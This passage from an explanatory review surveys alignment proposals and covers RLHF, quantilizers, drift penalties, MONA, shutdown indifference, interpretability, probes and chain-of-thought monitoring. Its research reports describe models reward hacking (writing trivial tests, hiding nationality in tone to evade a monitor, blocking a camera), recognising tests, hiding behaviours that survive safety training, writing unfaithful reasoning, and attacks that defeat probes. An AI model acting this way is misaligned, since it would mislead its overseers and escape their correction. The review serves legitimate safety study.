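RLHF was supposed to be part of these schemes. It would train the AI on human judgments that debate or amplification had improved. Irving and his co-authors expected that people wouldn't have time to judge every debate, so they planned to train a reward model on the judge's verdicts. The amplification paper likewise suggests that in many applications the reward would be learned from the judgments of a person with AI assistants.

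Christiano gave a similar account in 2023, in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, which defends his work on RLHF between 2017 and 2020. He thought the simplest plausible way to align AI was to have people evaluate what an AI's actions would lead to, and to train the AI to choose actions they rate highly. He expected simple versions to run into difficulties and perhaps fail completely, because consequences are hard to evaluate and an AI might turn against people too quickly for anyone to correct it. In his view, improving RLHF isn't automatically progress on alignment.

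Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) worked without debate or amplification as long as people could judge a model's answers unaided, so companies could use it to improve their products at once. Debate and amplification were meant for answers that people couldn't judge unaided, a problem those products didn't have yet. A commenter on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* says that most of the follow-up research didn't work that well for GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020. The same commenter doubts that RLHF needed alignment researchers to spread it, since the team behind ChatGPT already specialised in reinforcement learning and would have built something just as good.

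RLHF's best-known failure is that raters can't reliably reward true answers when they can't tell which answers are true. Its developers foresaw this and proposed remedies before RLHF became standard, but the industry adopted RLHF without those remedies.

### The missing guarantee

In theory, debate could achieve the most when the debaters could keep objecting until only a simple question remained. RLHF with unaided raters includes no objections, so it corresponds only to $\exists x\, H(q,x)$. Adding one critique of the answer extends this by one step, to $\exists x\, \forall y\; H(q,x,y)$, but only if the critic finds the best objection and the judge understands it. A critic that helps people after training may have no incentive to look for the best objection, because nobody rewards it for winning.

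The original guarantee for debate required debaters with unlimited computing power, so real systems never had it, and developers who use the simpler methods haven't given it up. The newer proof for prover-estimator debate makes more realistic assumptions about computing power, but it doesn't cover the simpler protocols that Kenton's and Elasky's teams tested. The evidence for those protocols is a measured improvement on mathematics, code and puzzles, where researchers could look up the right answer, but debate was supposed to help most on questions where they can't.

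## What became of proposals to limit how hard an AI optimizes?

Debate and amplification are meant to improve the judgments an AI learns from. Another group of proposals assumes that those judgments will always be wrong somewhere, and limits how far an AI can exploit the mistakes. Some restrict how hard it searches for the best action, and others restrict how much it may change the world, how far ahead it plans, or whether it acts at all. RLHF usually includes a limit of this kind, though its developers credit a source other than the safety proposal that the limit most resembles.

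### Quantilizers

An AI that maximizes a score will choose the highest-scoring action, even if that action scores highest only because the score is wrong. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) gives the example of an AI that has to make money on the stock market, regardless of whether it causes a crash. Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at MIRI, proposed the quantilizer as an alternative.

A quantilizer starts from a base distribution, which gives the probability that some trusted source, such as a person, would take each action. It ranks the actions by score and picks at random from the top fraction $q$ of that distribution. If the trusted source takes action $a$ with probability $p(a)$, then, ignoring ties at the boundary, the quantilizer takes it with probability:

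$$Q(a) = \begin{cases} p(a)/q & \text{if } a \text{ is in the top fraction } q \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

With $q = 1$, a quantilizer imitates the trusted source. As $q$ approaches zero, it becomes a maximizer limited to actions the source might take.

No action becomes more than $1/q$ times as likely as before. Let $c(a)$ be the harm that an action does, which is never negative and which nobody needs to know. Then:

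$$\sum_a Q(a)\,c(a) \;\le\; \frac{1}{q}\sum_a p(a)\,c(a)$$

Expected harm is therefore at most $1/q$ times what the trusted source would cause. This bound doesn't depend on the score, so it holds however badly the developers chose the score. Taylor also proved that quantilizing is the best strategy among those that keep harm this low.

The guarantee depends on how safe the base distribution is. With $q = 0.01$, harm can rise a hundredfold, so if a person would cause a disaster one time in a million, the quantilizer would cause one at most one time in 10,000. If the person's risk is one in a thousand, the quantilizer's could be one in ten.

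In *Towards Hodge-podge Alignment*, Nardo used a quantilizer as part of a combined system. A commenter asked whether the quantilizer might still pick the same action as a maximizer. It might, but the bound applies to that action too. An older worry about AI systems that settle for "good enough" is that they might delegate the task to a maximizer, since that is an effective way to get a good result. A quantilizer will rarely do this if the trusted source would rarely do it.

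### How the risk builds up

The bound covers only one decision, but a working AI makes many. If each of the person's decisions carries a base risk of one in a million, 1,000 of them carry a total risk of about 0.1 percent. For a quantilizer with $q = 0.01$, the total risk over 1,000 decisions is up to 9.5 percent, which is still about a hundred times as high.

The risk can be much greater if the harm comes from a combination of actions. Suppose a disaster requires three particular actions in a row, and a person takes each of them one time in a thousand, independently. The person's risk is one in a billion. If all three actions score well, the quantilizer may take each one time in ten, so its risk is one in a thousand, a million times higher. In general, quantilizing $n$ decisions separately can multiply such a risk by $(1/q)^n$.

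Treating all three actions as a single plan restores the original bound and limits the risk to one in ten million. But the AI then has to rank whole plans, which gets harder as the plans get longer. MIRI lists repeated decisions among the weaknesses that Taylor found.

Quantilizers are also weak when ordinary actions have very good or very bad results. People's actions may do a lot of hidden harm that equally large hidden benefits make up for, and a quantilizer could multiply the harm without multiplying the benefits. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, worked out when this matters. If the score may be far too high but never far too low, and people's own behaviour is adequate on average, a quantilizer has the best guaranteed performance. If the score may be far too low but never far too high, either imitating people or maximizing the score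 has a better guarantee. If it may be far wrong in both directions, only imitation has any guarantee.

Carey also tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks with deliberately flawed scores. In one, a hopping robot scored points for leaning forward, and an AI trained to maximize the score leaned until it fell over. Quantilizers beat the maximizers in all three tasks, but they clearly beat plain imitation only in the hopping task and did somewhat worse in the other two. One of those two was a pinball game, the only task where the theoretical guarantee applied, though a quantilizer trained on a few hundred games only approximates the one in the proof.

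### The penalty for drifting

OpenAI researchers faced the same problem when they began training language models on human judgments. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, trained a reward model $r$ on people's comparisons of texts. They then trained the language model $\pi$ on a modified reward, which includes a penalty for drifting from the original model $\rho$:

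$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\rho(y \mid x)}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is the answer and $\beta$ sets the penalty's strength. If the new model gives an answer more often than the original did, that answer receives a lower reward. Averaged over answers, the logarithm is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. One purpose of the penalty was to keep the model where the reward model's scores were still valid. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the penalty as a typical part of RLHF.

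This sounds much like Taylor's reasoning, but Ziegler and colleagues say they followed work by Natasha Jaques and colleagues, who had used the method to fine-tune models for music and dialogue. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), dialogue agents used the penalty well before large language models became popular. This evidence suggests the penalty was either an independent rediscovery of Taylor's idea or a separate idea that serves the same need.

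Best-of-$n$ sampling is mathematically closer to a quantilizer. A model writes $n$ answers and the developer keeps the one the reward model scores highest. An answer $y$ can win only if it is among the $n$, which happens with a probability of at most $n\,p(y)$, where $p(y)$ is the probability that the model writes it in a single try. So choosing the best of 100 answers makes any answer at most 100 times more likely, the same bound as a quantilizer with $q = 0.01$. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) credits the method to a 2020 paper by Stiennon and colleagues, and anyone who could generate several answers and score them might have thought of it. Carey found another likely rediscovery in a 2017 method for planning with a learned model of the world.

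The drift penalty that developers adopted resembles Taylor's limit but lacks its guarantee, because it penalizes average drift and doesn't cap the probability of any single answer. A quantilizer with $q = 0.01$ has a KL divergence of $\ln 100$, or about 4.6, from the original model. Another model with the same divergence could give an answer 38 percent of the time even if the original model gave it only one time in a million. The quantilizer would give that answer at most one time in 10,000.

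There are practical reasons for this. Reinforcement learning can apply a drift penalty directly, but how to train a quantilizer is an open problem, according to a comment on the newsletter of Forethought, a research organisation. Best-of-$n$ requires no training, but the developer has to generate $n$ answers every time.

### When the drift penalty fails

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that a penalty for drifting from the original model can fail if the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that very large errors are rare but far more common than under a bell curve. A model can then earn an arbitrarily high reward with almost no drift while being no more useful than the original.

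For example, suppose a model gives a certain answer one time in a million, and that answer wrongly earns a reward of a million. If training makes the model give this answer one time in 10,000, its average reward rises by about 99 points, while its KL divergence from the original model is less than 0.001. The penalty is tiny because the model behaves as before in nearly every case.

If the errors are light-tailed and unrelated to the true quality of an answer, weakening the penalty can produce answers of arbitrarily high quality. Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models and found their scores consistent with light tails. They also searched for nonsense text that would earn an extreme reward, but the best they found raised the score so little, and was so unlikely under the original model, that producing it would not have been worth the penalty. However, they think that errors and quality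 are probably related in practice, and that future reward models might have heavier tails. They also think the penalty can't be the only reason RLHF has worked so far.

A quantilizer with a tiny $q$ keeps only the answers that score above a very high threshold. If the errors in the score are independent of quality and sufficiently heavy-tailed, those answers are, on average, no better than the original model's, though Taylor's bound on harm still holds.

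Best-of-$n$ has a similar limit. As $n$ grows, the selected answer first improves and then gets worse, because a larger sample is more likely to include one that fools the reward model. *Evaluation of Best-of-N Sampling Strategies for Language Model Alignment* (2025) cites an experiment in which a quarter of the preference labels were wrong, roughly the rate at which real raters disagree, and quality fell once $n$ passed 16. The same paper studies versions that add a penalty for drift. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) draws the number of answers at random, which comes very close to the best possible trade-off between reward and drift. *From Curiosity to Caution* (April 2026) makes the selection more pessimistic without retraining the reward model. Researchers are still repairing these methods, mostly without reference to quantilizers.

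A deeper objection applies to all of these methods. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, point out that an action's distance from a reference model isn't directly related to how dangerous the action is or how hard it is to supervise. A harmless joke in an unusual style may be far from what the reference model would write, while a disastrous change to one line of code may be close to it. They also say it is hard to choose the strength of the penalty if nobody can detect the bad behaviour it is supposed to prevent.

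### Penalties for changing the world

Impact penalties are based on an AI's effects on the world. In 2018, Victoria Krakovna and colleagues at DeepMind proposed relative reachability, which penalizes an AI for making states of the world harder to reach than if it had done nothing. The penalty is large for breaking a vase, because no state with the vase intact can be reached afterward, but small for moving it, because someone can move it back.

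Attainable utility preservation, which Alexander Turner and colleagues proposed in 2019, replaces states with goals. The developer gives the AI its main reward $R$ and a set of extra goals, which can be arbitrary. Before each action $a$, the AI compares how well it could pursue each extra goal $i$ after that action with how well it could do so after doing nothing, written $\varnothing$:

$$R'(s,a) = R(s,a) - \lambda \sum_i \big|\,Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,\varnothing)\,\big|$$

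Here $s$ is the current state, $Q_i$ is the reward the AI could expect to collect if it pursued goal $i$ from then on, and $\lambda$ is the strength of the penalty. The method penalizes gains in ability as well as losses. An AI that seized a power station could pursue almost any goal better, so it would receive a large penalty even though nobody had listed power stations as off-limits.

The main objections concern what the penalty compares the world with. Suppose an AI earns a reward for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt that would have smashed it. If the penalty compares the world with one in which the AI never acted, the AI can reduce the penalty by collecting the reward and then putting the vase back on the belt. Comparing the world with its starting state instead gives the AI a reason to stop other people from changing anything. The right value of $\lambda$, the penalty's weight, is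 also unclear. If it is too low, the AI can still do damage, and if it is too high, the AI does nothing. The penalty also discourages useful jobs that are supposed to have a large impact, such as curing a disease.

Impact penalties may have seen little reuse, but the evidence is thin. Farquhar and colleagues list seven existing ways to limit reward hacking, including quantilization, and Dung and Mai chose seven techniques from categories they consider highly influential. Neither list includes an impact penalty, but neither is a survey of what companies use. Researchers first tested both impact measures in small grid worlds, where a program can work out which states are reachable. An agent that sends emails and edits code can't do that. Developers do limit their agents' impact with permissions, but these aren't derived from impact penalties, and they require someone to decide in advance which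 actions to forbid.

### Training an AI to be short-sighted

In 2014, Paul Christiano proposed approval-directed agents, which would take the action their overseer would rate most highly rather than the one expected to produce the best outcome. The overseer would have to think ahead, but the agent wouldn't need goals about the future.

Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind turned this into a training method called Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA). In ordinary reinforcement learning, an AI learns to take the action that leads to the highest total reward, including all the rewards that come later. With MONA, it learns to take the action $a$ that maximizes only:

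$$r^I(s,a) + r^A(s,a)$$

The first term is the immediate reward, and the second is the overseer's approval, a forecast of how useful the action will be later. The overseer must make this forecast without seeing what the action leads to. An AI trained this way gains nothing from preparing a trick that would raise its reward several steps later, unless the overseer approves of the preparation itself.

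In one experiment, a language model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. With ordinary training, it learned to write correct but trivial tests that all had the same answer, then code that passed them without solving the problem. Its measured reward was higher than with MONA, which used the same feedback, but its code did worse on independent tests. The setup was somewhat artificial because the model was already good at such problems, so the researchers had to make room for improvement by telling it that it was a bad programmer who should write incorrect solutions.

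In another experiment, a model summarized loan applications and then decided on each one using only its summary. In these synthetic applications, nationality always predicted the right decision, while income and expenses did so only 70 percent of the time. A monitor penalized any mention of nationality in the summary. The model with ordinary training still scored higher than is possible without using nationality. It described the same finances more negatively for English applicants than for Welsh ones, then based its decision on that tone. The model trained with MONA didn't do this, and its score was roughly the best possible without using nationality.

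The monitor may have had little to do with this behavior, even though it looks like a model learning to evade its monitor. When the researchers accidentally reversed the penalty and rewarded mentions of nationality, the model still hid the information in its tone.

The third experiment was a grid world in which an AI could block a camera and then score twice. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports figures from the original team's published data and from a new pilot. In the pilot, a trained classifier replaced the perfect approval used previously.

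| Training | Exploited the camera | Did the task as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA, perfect approval | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| MONA, learned approval (pilot) | 0.0% | 11.9% |

The last row is weak evidence about safety. Heath trained that AI for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original work, and attributes its low success rate to the short training. An AI that can rarely do the task has had little chance to learn to cheat at it. Because the pilot changed the amount of training as well as the approval, it can't show how much MONA depends on the quality of the approval.

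### What MONA leaves open

MONA doesn't stop an AI from cheating within a single step. In the programming experiment, a model could still write code that recognised each test and returned the expected answer. Farquhar and colleagues argue that such tricks are easier to detect, and recommend combining MONA with better oversight of single steps.

The method also needs an overseer who prefers honest steps at least slightly. In *David Lindner on Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval*, Filan (2025) asked why MONA didn't produce trivial tests, which are just as correct as thorough ones. Lindner, who worked on the method, thinks the AI that rated the tests probably scored thorough ones somewhat higher, although its instructions mentioned only correctness. The team never tried rewarding correctness alone. Filan also raised researcher Richard Ngo's objection that an overseer can be wrong about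 where an action will lead, so an AI may learn to take steps that look good to the overseer but lead somewhere bad.

Basing approval on real results would correct such mistakes but brings back the original problem. When the researchers let a frozen copy of the model finish each loan decision and used the outcome as the approval, the trained model again learned to encode nationality in its summaries.

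MONA's main drawback is that it gives up good strategies that people don't understand. In its 2016 match against Lee Sedol, the Go program AlphaGo played a move that top players first took for a blunder and later considered brilliant. An overseer wouldn't have approved it in advance. Farquhar and colleagues prove that MONA does at least as well as imitating an expert if the approval accurately reflects how the expert would continue, and that it is optimal if the approval is perfect. Otherwise it will usually earn less reward than ordinary training.

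Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend MONA for current systems, whose tricks developers can still detect and correct. They developed it for AI whose plans people can no longer follow. MONA is therefore a method to keep in reserve, and a better one than most because it already has published code and experiments. It is also the clearest case of direct reuse among these proposals. Farquhar and colleagues cite approval-directed agents as having a similar aim, and say they formalized the idea so they could test it.

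### AI that accepts being switched off

A short-sighted AI has less reason to resist shutdown, but some researchers have tried to remove the reason directly. In 2015, Nate Soares and three colleagues analysed utility indifference, which pays an AI compensation if someone presses its off switch. Let $U_N$ be the AI's normal goal and $U_S$ the goal of shutting down. If someone presses the switch, the AI receives:

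$$U_S + \big(E[U_N \mid \text{not pressed}] - E[U_S \mid \text{pressed}]\big)$$

The compensation equals, on average, what the AI would have received if no one had pressed the shutdown button. If the AI expects 100 points from carrying on and none from shutting down, it gets 100 points of compensation and has no reason to prevent anyone from pressing the button.

The AI has no reason to keep the switch working either. If maintaining the switch would lower its score by one point, the AI will let it break, and it may build other AI systems that have no switch. Soares and colleagues concluded that none of the proposals they examined met all their requirements, even in a simple model.

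The philosopher Elliott Thornley has proposed a different solution to the problem that Soares and colleagues defined, without their compensation scheme. Thornley's agents have preferences only between outcomes in which they run for the same length of time. Such an agent prefers doing more work in an hour to doing less, but has no preference between being shut down after one hour and after two, so it has no reason to give anything up to delay a shutdown. In early grid-world experiments, Thornley and colleagues trained agents to choose roughly at random between running for a short time and a long time, and to work effectively in either case. Dung and Mai recommend keeping agents of this kind in reserve.

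### From oracles to guardrails

An older idea was to build an oracle, an AI that only answers questions. But a capable oracle with its own goals could use its answers to manipulate people. Even a safe oracle can be impractical, because many customers want an AI that does the work itself.

Scientist AI, which Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed in 2025, is meant to address the first problem by having no goals. One part of the system forms theories that might explain what it has observed, and the other uses those theories to answer questions and estimates how uncertain those answers are. In the long-term plan, developers would train both parts from scratch to approximate the probabilities that follow from the evidence, without rewarding the system for pleasing people. The aim is close to that of an oracle, but this similarity isn't evidence that Bengio and colleagues directly reused the oracle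 proposal.

The proposal also addresses the second problem, by using Scientist AI as a guardrail for AI agents that other developers have built in the usual way. Before an agent acts, the guardrail would estimate the probability that the action causes serious harm, and block the action if that probability is too high. Customers could then keep their agents, since Scientist AI would be added to other kinds of AI instead of replacing them all.

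Used as a layer, the guardrail could fail in a way that an oracle working alone wouldn't. Google DeepMind's warning against training a model on its monitor's verdicts applies to guardrails too, because an agent trained that way could learn which actions are more harmful than the guardrail estimates. The guardrail could report its estimates honestly and still miss those actions.

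## What became of proposals to check a model from the inside?

A guardrail estimates how much harm an agent's action would do. Other proposals look at how the agent chose that action, by examining its network's internal activity or reading the reasoning it writes before it answers. A deceptive model could behave perfectly whenever people were watching, but proponents hope its computations would be much harder to fake. The most ambitious of these proposals has fallen far short of its goal, but a simple technique from 2016 now runs in commercial products.

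### Reverse-engineering a network

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the most ambitious branch of interpretability, hoped to reverse-engineer networks completely, as a programmer might reconstruct a program's source code from the instructions a processor runs. If they succeeded, people could check a model's goals by reading them, and microscope AI would have the transparency tools it needs.

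The main obstacle is that a network seems to store many more concepts than it has neurons, so a single neuron responds to several unrelated things. Sparse autoencoders are the best-known attempt to separate them. At any point in the network, its activity is a list of numbers, or activation vector, $x$. A sparse autoencoder is a small extra network that learns to rebuild $x$ from a large dictionary of directions $d_i$:

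$$x \approx b + \sum_i f_i(x)\,d_i$$

Here $f_i(x)$ is the strength of feature $i$, and $b$ is a constant. Training rewards an accurate reconstruction but penalizes using many features at once, so nearly all the strengths are zero for any given text. Ideally, each feature stands for one concept a person can recognize, such as legal language or an attempt to deceive.

Critics had long doubted that explanations of this kind could be trusted. In 2018, Julius Adebayo and colleagues tested methods that highlight the parts of an image a network supposedly relied on. Some methods produced nearly the same picture after the researchers scrambled the network's weights, so the picture couldn't have explained what the network had learned. In 2023, Stephen Casper argued that researchers too often judged a tool by whether its explanations looked plausible rather than by whether it helped with a practical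 task.

### Google DeepMind's negative results

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran a test much like the ones Casper wanted. They tried to detect harmful requests from the activity inside Gemma 2, a small open model, and compared sparse autoencoders with a linear probe, a much simpler classifier. They trained both on about 4,000 prompts, then tested them on 3,850 prompts from other sources. Some of these used unfamiliar jailbreaks, tricks for getting around a model's safety training.

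The linear probe was nearly perfect, even on unfamiliar prompts. The team had expected the autoencoders to do better there, because a classifier built from a few meaningful concepts should be less likely to pick up accidental patterns. A classifier that used one autoencoder feature couldn't fit the training examples. One that used about 20 could, but it did distinctly worse than the probe on the new prompts. Further training on conversations closed only about half the gap. The probe also did worse on the autoencoder's reconstruction than on the original activity, so the reconstruction had lost relevant information.

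The autoencoders did help the team find accidental formatting differences between the harmful and harmless prompts. The team removed those differences before the comparison, which slightly favored the probe. But *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) reports similar results with simple methods, so even this benefit may not require an autoencoder.

A good reconstruction turned out to be weak evidence that an autoencoder had found the right concepts. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested four leading designs on artificial data they had made from known features. Three of the designs recovered only 7 to 9 percent of those features, even though their reconstructions accounted for about 71 percent of the variation in the data.

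Smith and colleagues deprioritized basic research on sparse autoencoders but kept them as a tool for exploring puzzling behavior. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) similarly argue in *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* that autoencoders are good at discovering concepts nobody had thought to look for, even if simpler methods are better at acting on known ones. That would explain why the Google DeepMind team's autoencoders could expose a formatting quirk but did worse than a probe at detecting harmful intent, which people already knew how to label.

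### One layer among several

Neel Nanda, who leads that Google DeepMind team, once believed that interpretability was the realistic way to make highly reliable safeguards, but argued against this view in May 2025. People who favor interpretability usually point out that a model can fake its behavior, but Nanda thinks they overlook equally serious problems with looking inside. The tools make errors, and researchers who find no deception may have missed it. Nanda expects that neither interpretability nor studying behavior will be highly reliable against superintelligence without a breakthrough, but thinks interpretability belongs in a portfolio because its mistakes may differ from those of other methods.

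One reply was that if researchers understood 99.9 percent of a model, they could run only that part and leave out the rest, along with anything hidden in it. Another researcher answered that even the best explanations so far account for at most about 20 to 50 percent of the tiny parts of a model they cover. A better argument for interpretability was that companies put great effort into making a model's answers sound friendly, which could make the answers a poor guide to its aims and its internal activity a more informative one.

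Later that year, the podcast host Robert Wiblin introduced an interview with Nanda by reporting that the field's most ambitious vision was "probably dead". In December, Nanda's team proposed a replacement in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025). Researchers would stop aiming for complete reverse-engineering and instead test their progress on measurable tasks related to safety. The team regretted spending much of 2024 improving the reconstruction scores of sparse autoencoders, which had taught it little about whether the autoencoders were useful.

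The team's main example of the new approach is Anthropic's audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release. The measured rate of misaligned behavior on the existing alignment tests had fallen to 0 percent, but the model had also become much better at recognising tests. Anthropic's researchers found a direction in the model's activity associated with recognising a test. When they subtracted it while the model ran, the measured rate rose to roughly 8 percent. That isn't a reliable estimate of how the model would behave in use, because the subtraction only partly removed its awareness of being tested, but it was enough to show that the original 0 percent couldn't be trusted.

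Some readers thought the team had given up too much. One commenter complained that much of the field no longer even attempts the kind of research that could solve misalignment, though another, a sceptic since at least 2021, thought the outcome had been entirely foreseeable. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* objects that if researchers keep only the tools that beat simple alternatives, they will select for good scores rather than understanding. That objection is reasonable, since an idea may need years of work before it beats the simple alternatives. But without the comparison with linear probes, the team might have kept improving a measure that didn't matter.

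### How a linear probe works

A linear probe also uses a direction in a model's activity, but only to measure something. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, describe how Google DeepMind builds probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks:

1. Developers collect prompts and label each one as an attack or as harmless.
2. They run the prompts through the model and record the activation vector $x_j$ at one middle layer for each token (a word or part of a word).
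3. They adjust a list of weights $w$ and a constant $b$ until attacks get high scores and harmless prompts get low ones.
4. They choose a threshold above which the system will act, for example by refusing the request.

For a prompt with $n$ tokens, the score of the simplest probe is:

$$s = b + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} w \cdot x_j$$

The model has to compute every $x_j$ anyway to answer the user, so the probe adds almost no cost.

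A probe that averages over the whole prompt can miss a short attack in a long prompt. For example, a 50-token attack in the middle of 900,000 tokens of ordinary code barely changes the average. The probe that Google DeepMind selected therefore takes weighted averages over windows of ten tokens and uses the highest result. The table compares both probes with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a language model that reads and classifies each prompt.

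| | Simple linear probe | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short attacks missed | 13.7% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Long attacks missed | 99.1% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Attacks over several turns missed | 63.3% | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Attacks rewritten by an AI missed | 47.6% | 42.5% | 20.7% |
| False alarms on ordinary short prompts | 1.1% | 0.7% | 0.3% |

The selected probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as the language model. The probe can also decide the clear cases and pass the uncertain ones to Flash. This combined system had a lower overall error than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, though the margins of error were wide. Google has put probes into versions of Gemini that the public uses. Kramár and colleagues warn that their techniques don't significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to them.

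### What a probe adds to a deployed system

Anthropic's system also starts with a probe. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes how the system screens conversations with Claude Sonnet 4.5 for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In a month-long trial on real traffic, the probe sent about 5.5 percent of conversations to a larger classifier, and the system flagged 0.05 percent for refusal. It used about a fortieth of the computing power of an earlier version in which the larger classifier checked everything.

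The evidence that the probe also made the system safer is weaker. Hired attackers found one serious vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts against the system with the probe, compared with five in 569,000 attempts against an earlier two-stage system without one. At the earlier system's rate, we would expect 1.7 in 198,000 attempts, so the difference could easily be chance. In a separate test on about 7,000 recorded attacks, a probe and a classifier together did substantially better than either alone, and their scores were less correlated than those of two classifiers.

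Both companies' systems are less redundant than they look. The probe determines which cases go to the larger model, so the larger model never checks an attack that the probe confidently passes. In Anthropic's system, even the cases that reach the larger classifier get a single score, a weighted average of the probe's score and the classifier's. The probe and the classifier are therefore parts of one layer. They would be two layers if each could block a conversation by itself, but then the larger classifier would have to run on every conversation, which would take more compute.

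These successes owe little to ambitious interpretability, which supplied some of the researchers and their reason for changing direction, but not the technique. Kramár and colleagues credit linear probes to Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio, who introduced them in 2016 to study what the layers of a network had learned. Four of the seven researchers who built Google DeepMind's probes had also worked on the comparison with sparse autoencoders, which found that probes needed little compute and worked surprisingly well.

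### Eliciting latent knowledge

Google's and Anthropic's probes detect people misusing a model. It is harder to detect information that a model has but doesn't report. Christiano and colleagues posed this problem in 2021 with their example of a diamond in a vault, and called it eliciting latent knowledge (ELK). They expected to make significant progress by the end of 2022, or at least to learn why the problem was hard.

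The reporter in the counterexample, called a "human simulator", answers with whatever a person would believe after watching the video. Training can't separate it from an honest reporter even when people label every case correctly. If some labels are wrong, training would favor the human simulator, because it reproduces the mistakes and an honest reporter doesn't.

Some entrants in the Alignment Research Center's prize competition tried to recognise the human simulator by its internal workings. The Center's *ELK prize results* describes a proposal to check whether a reporter's internal activity helps another model predict what people will believe. But an honest reporter might fail the same check, because it also has to express its answers in human concepts.

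In 2022, Collin Burns and three colleagues tried to avoid the problem by using no human labels at all. Their method, contrast-consistent search, relies on the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true. It turns each question into a pair of texts, one answering "yes" and the other "no", and records the model's activity on both. After removing the average difference between the "yes" and "no" texts, it trains a probe to give each text a probability of being true, $p^+$ and $p^-$. The probe learns to minimize:

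$$\big(p^+ - (1-p^-)\big)^2 + \min(p^+,\,p^-)^2$$

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to one. The second stops the probe from assigning 50 percent to everything. Across six models and ten sets of questions, the method was about 4 percentage points more accurate on average than asking the model directly. It also stayed accurate when a misleading prompt led the model to give wrong answers.

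The weakness is that properties other than truth also have this structure. In 2023, Sebastian Farquhar and others at Google DeepMind proved that a probe can satisfy both terms by tracking any yes-or-no property of a question. For example, let $h$ be 1 if the question mentions a banana and 0 otherwise. A probe that always outputs $p^+ = h$ and $p^- = 1-h$ satisfies both terms perfectly but carries no information about the answer. In experiments, when the researchers added irrelevant words to the texts, the method often produced a probe that tracked those words. When they added the opinion of a character called Alice, the probe often tracked her opinion, which is uncomfortably close to what the human simulator does.

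Contrast-consistent search has the same goal as ELK, but that doesn't prove it came from the 2021 report. The link is clearer at the research group EleutherAI, which credits Christiano and ARC with identifying the problem that its *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* project works on. Cunningham and colleagues cite Burns's paper as a source for their probes, although they train them with labels, which Burns had set out to avoid.

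### Probes for deception

Most later attempts to catch a lying model have again used labels. Developers show the model examples of honest and dishonest answers, train a probe to tell them apart, and hope the probe also works on lies they didn't anticipate. This resembles training a reporter on easy cases, a strategy Christiano and colleagues rejected without measuring how often it would fail.

The results have been mixed. In 2023, Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann found that probes for truth failed to generalize in basic ways, for example from ordinary statements to negated ones. In 2024, Anthropic researchers tested probes on models from Hubinger's experiment whose hidden behavior had survived safety training. They trained the probes on little more than the model answering "yes" or "no" when asked whether it was doing something dangerous. The probes scored a case where the model was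 about to misbehave higher than one where it wasn't more than 99 percent of the time.

Apollo Research, a group that studies deceptive AI, published a broader test in 2025. Apollo's probes caught 95 to 99 percent of a 70-billion-parameter model's deceptive answers, with false alarms set at 1 percent of ordinary conversations. Apollo still considered the probes too weak to be a robust defense. If a model gave a million answers and 100 were deceptive, a probe that caught 95 of those would also raise about 10,000 false alarms, so only about one alarm in 106 would be real. Such a probe might help a developer choose which answers to examine more closely, but the developer couldn't shut the model down at every alarm.

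A determined attacker can also defeat probes. Luke Bailey and colleagues showed in 2024 that someone who could optimize inputs against a probe for harmful requests could often cut its detection rate from 100 percent to zero, while the model still complied most of the time. The attack is harder for ordinary users because they can't see a model's internal activity.

### Reading what a model writes

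Many models now write out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they answer. In 2022, Tamera Lanham proposed a safety method based on this text, called externalized reasoning oversight. A model would think in plain language, and an overseer would check the text for signs of deception before anyone used the answer. Lanham recognised that this works only if the answer depends on the text and the text means what it appears to mean, and proposed research on making both true.

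Lanham and colleagues at Anthropic tested the first condition in 2023. They cut a model's reasoning short or inserted mistakes, then checked whether its answer changed. The effect varied greatly between tasks, and on most tasks larger models relied less on their written reasoning. In 2025, another Anthropic team added hints to questions. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, it mentioned doing so only about a quarter of the time.

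A monitor can still work with an incomplete account of how a model reached its answer, as long as the text reveals bad intentions often enough. A model that has to work through a long task in writing has fewer chances to leave those intentions out. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* reports that reading the reasoning works far better than watching actions and final outputs alone, and that longer reasoning is easier to monitor.

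*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), written by researchers from several companies and institutes, calls the approach promising but imperfect and recommends it "alongside existing safety methods". Its supporters therefore presented it from the start as one layer of safety among several, which is unusual in this field. They also warned that it might be fragile. Developers taught models to reason in writing mainly because it improved their answers, so the chance to monitor that reasoning was largely a by-product, and another change that improves performance could just as easily remove it. For example, a developer who penalizes long reasoning to save money encourages the model to compress it, which *Monitoring Monitorability* lists as a risk.

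### How reliable the reading is now

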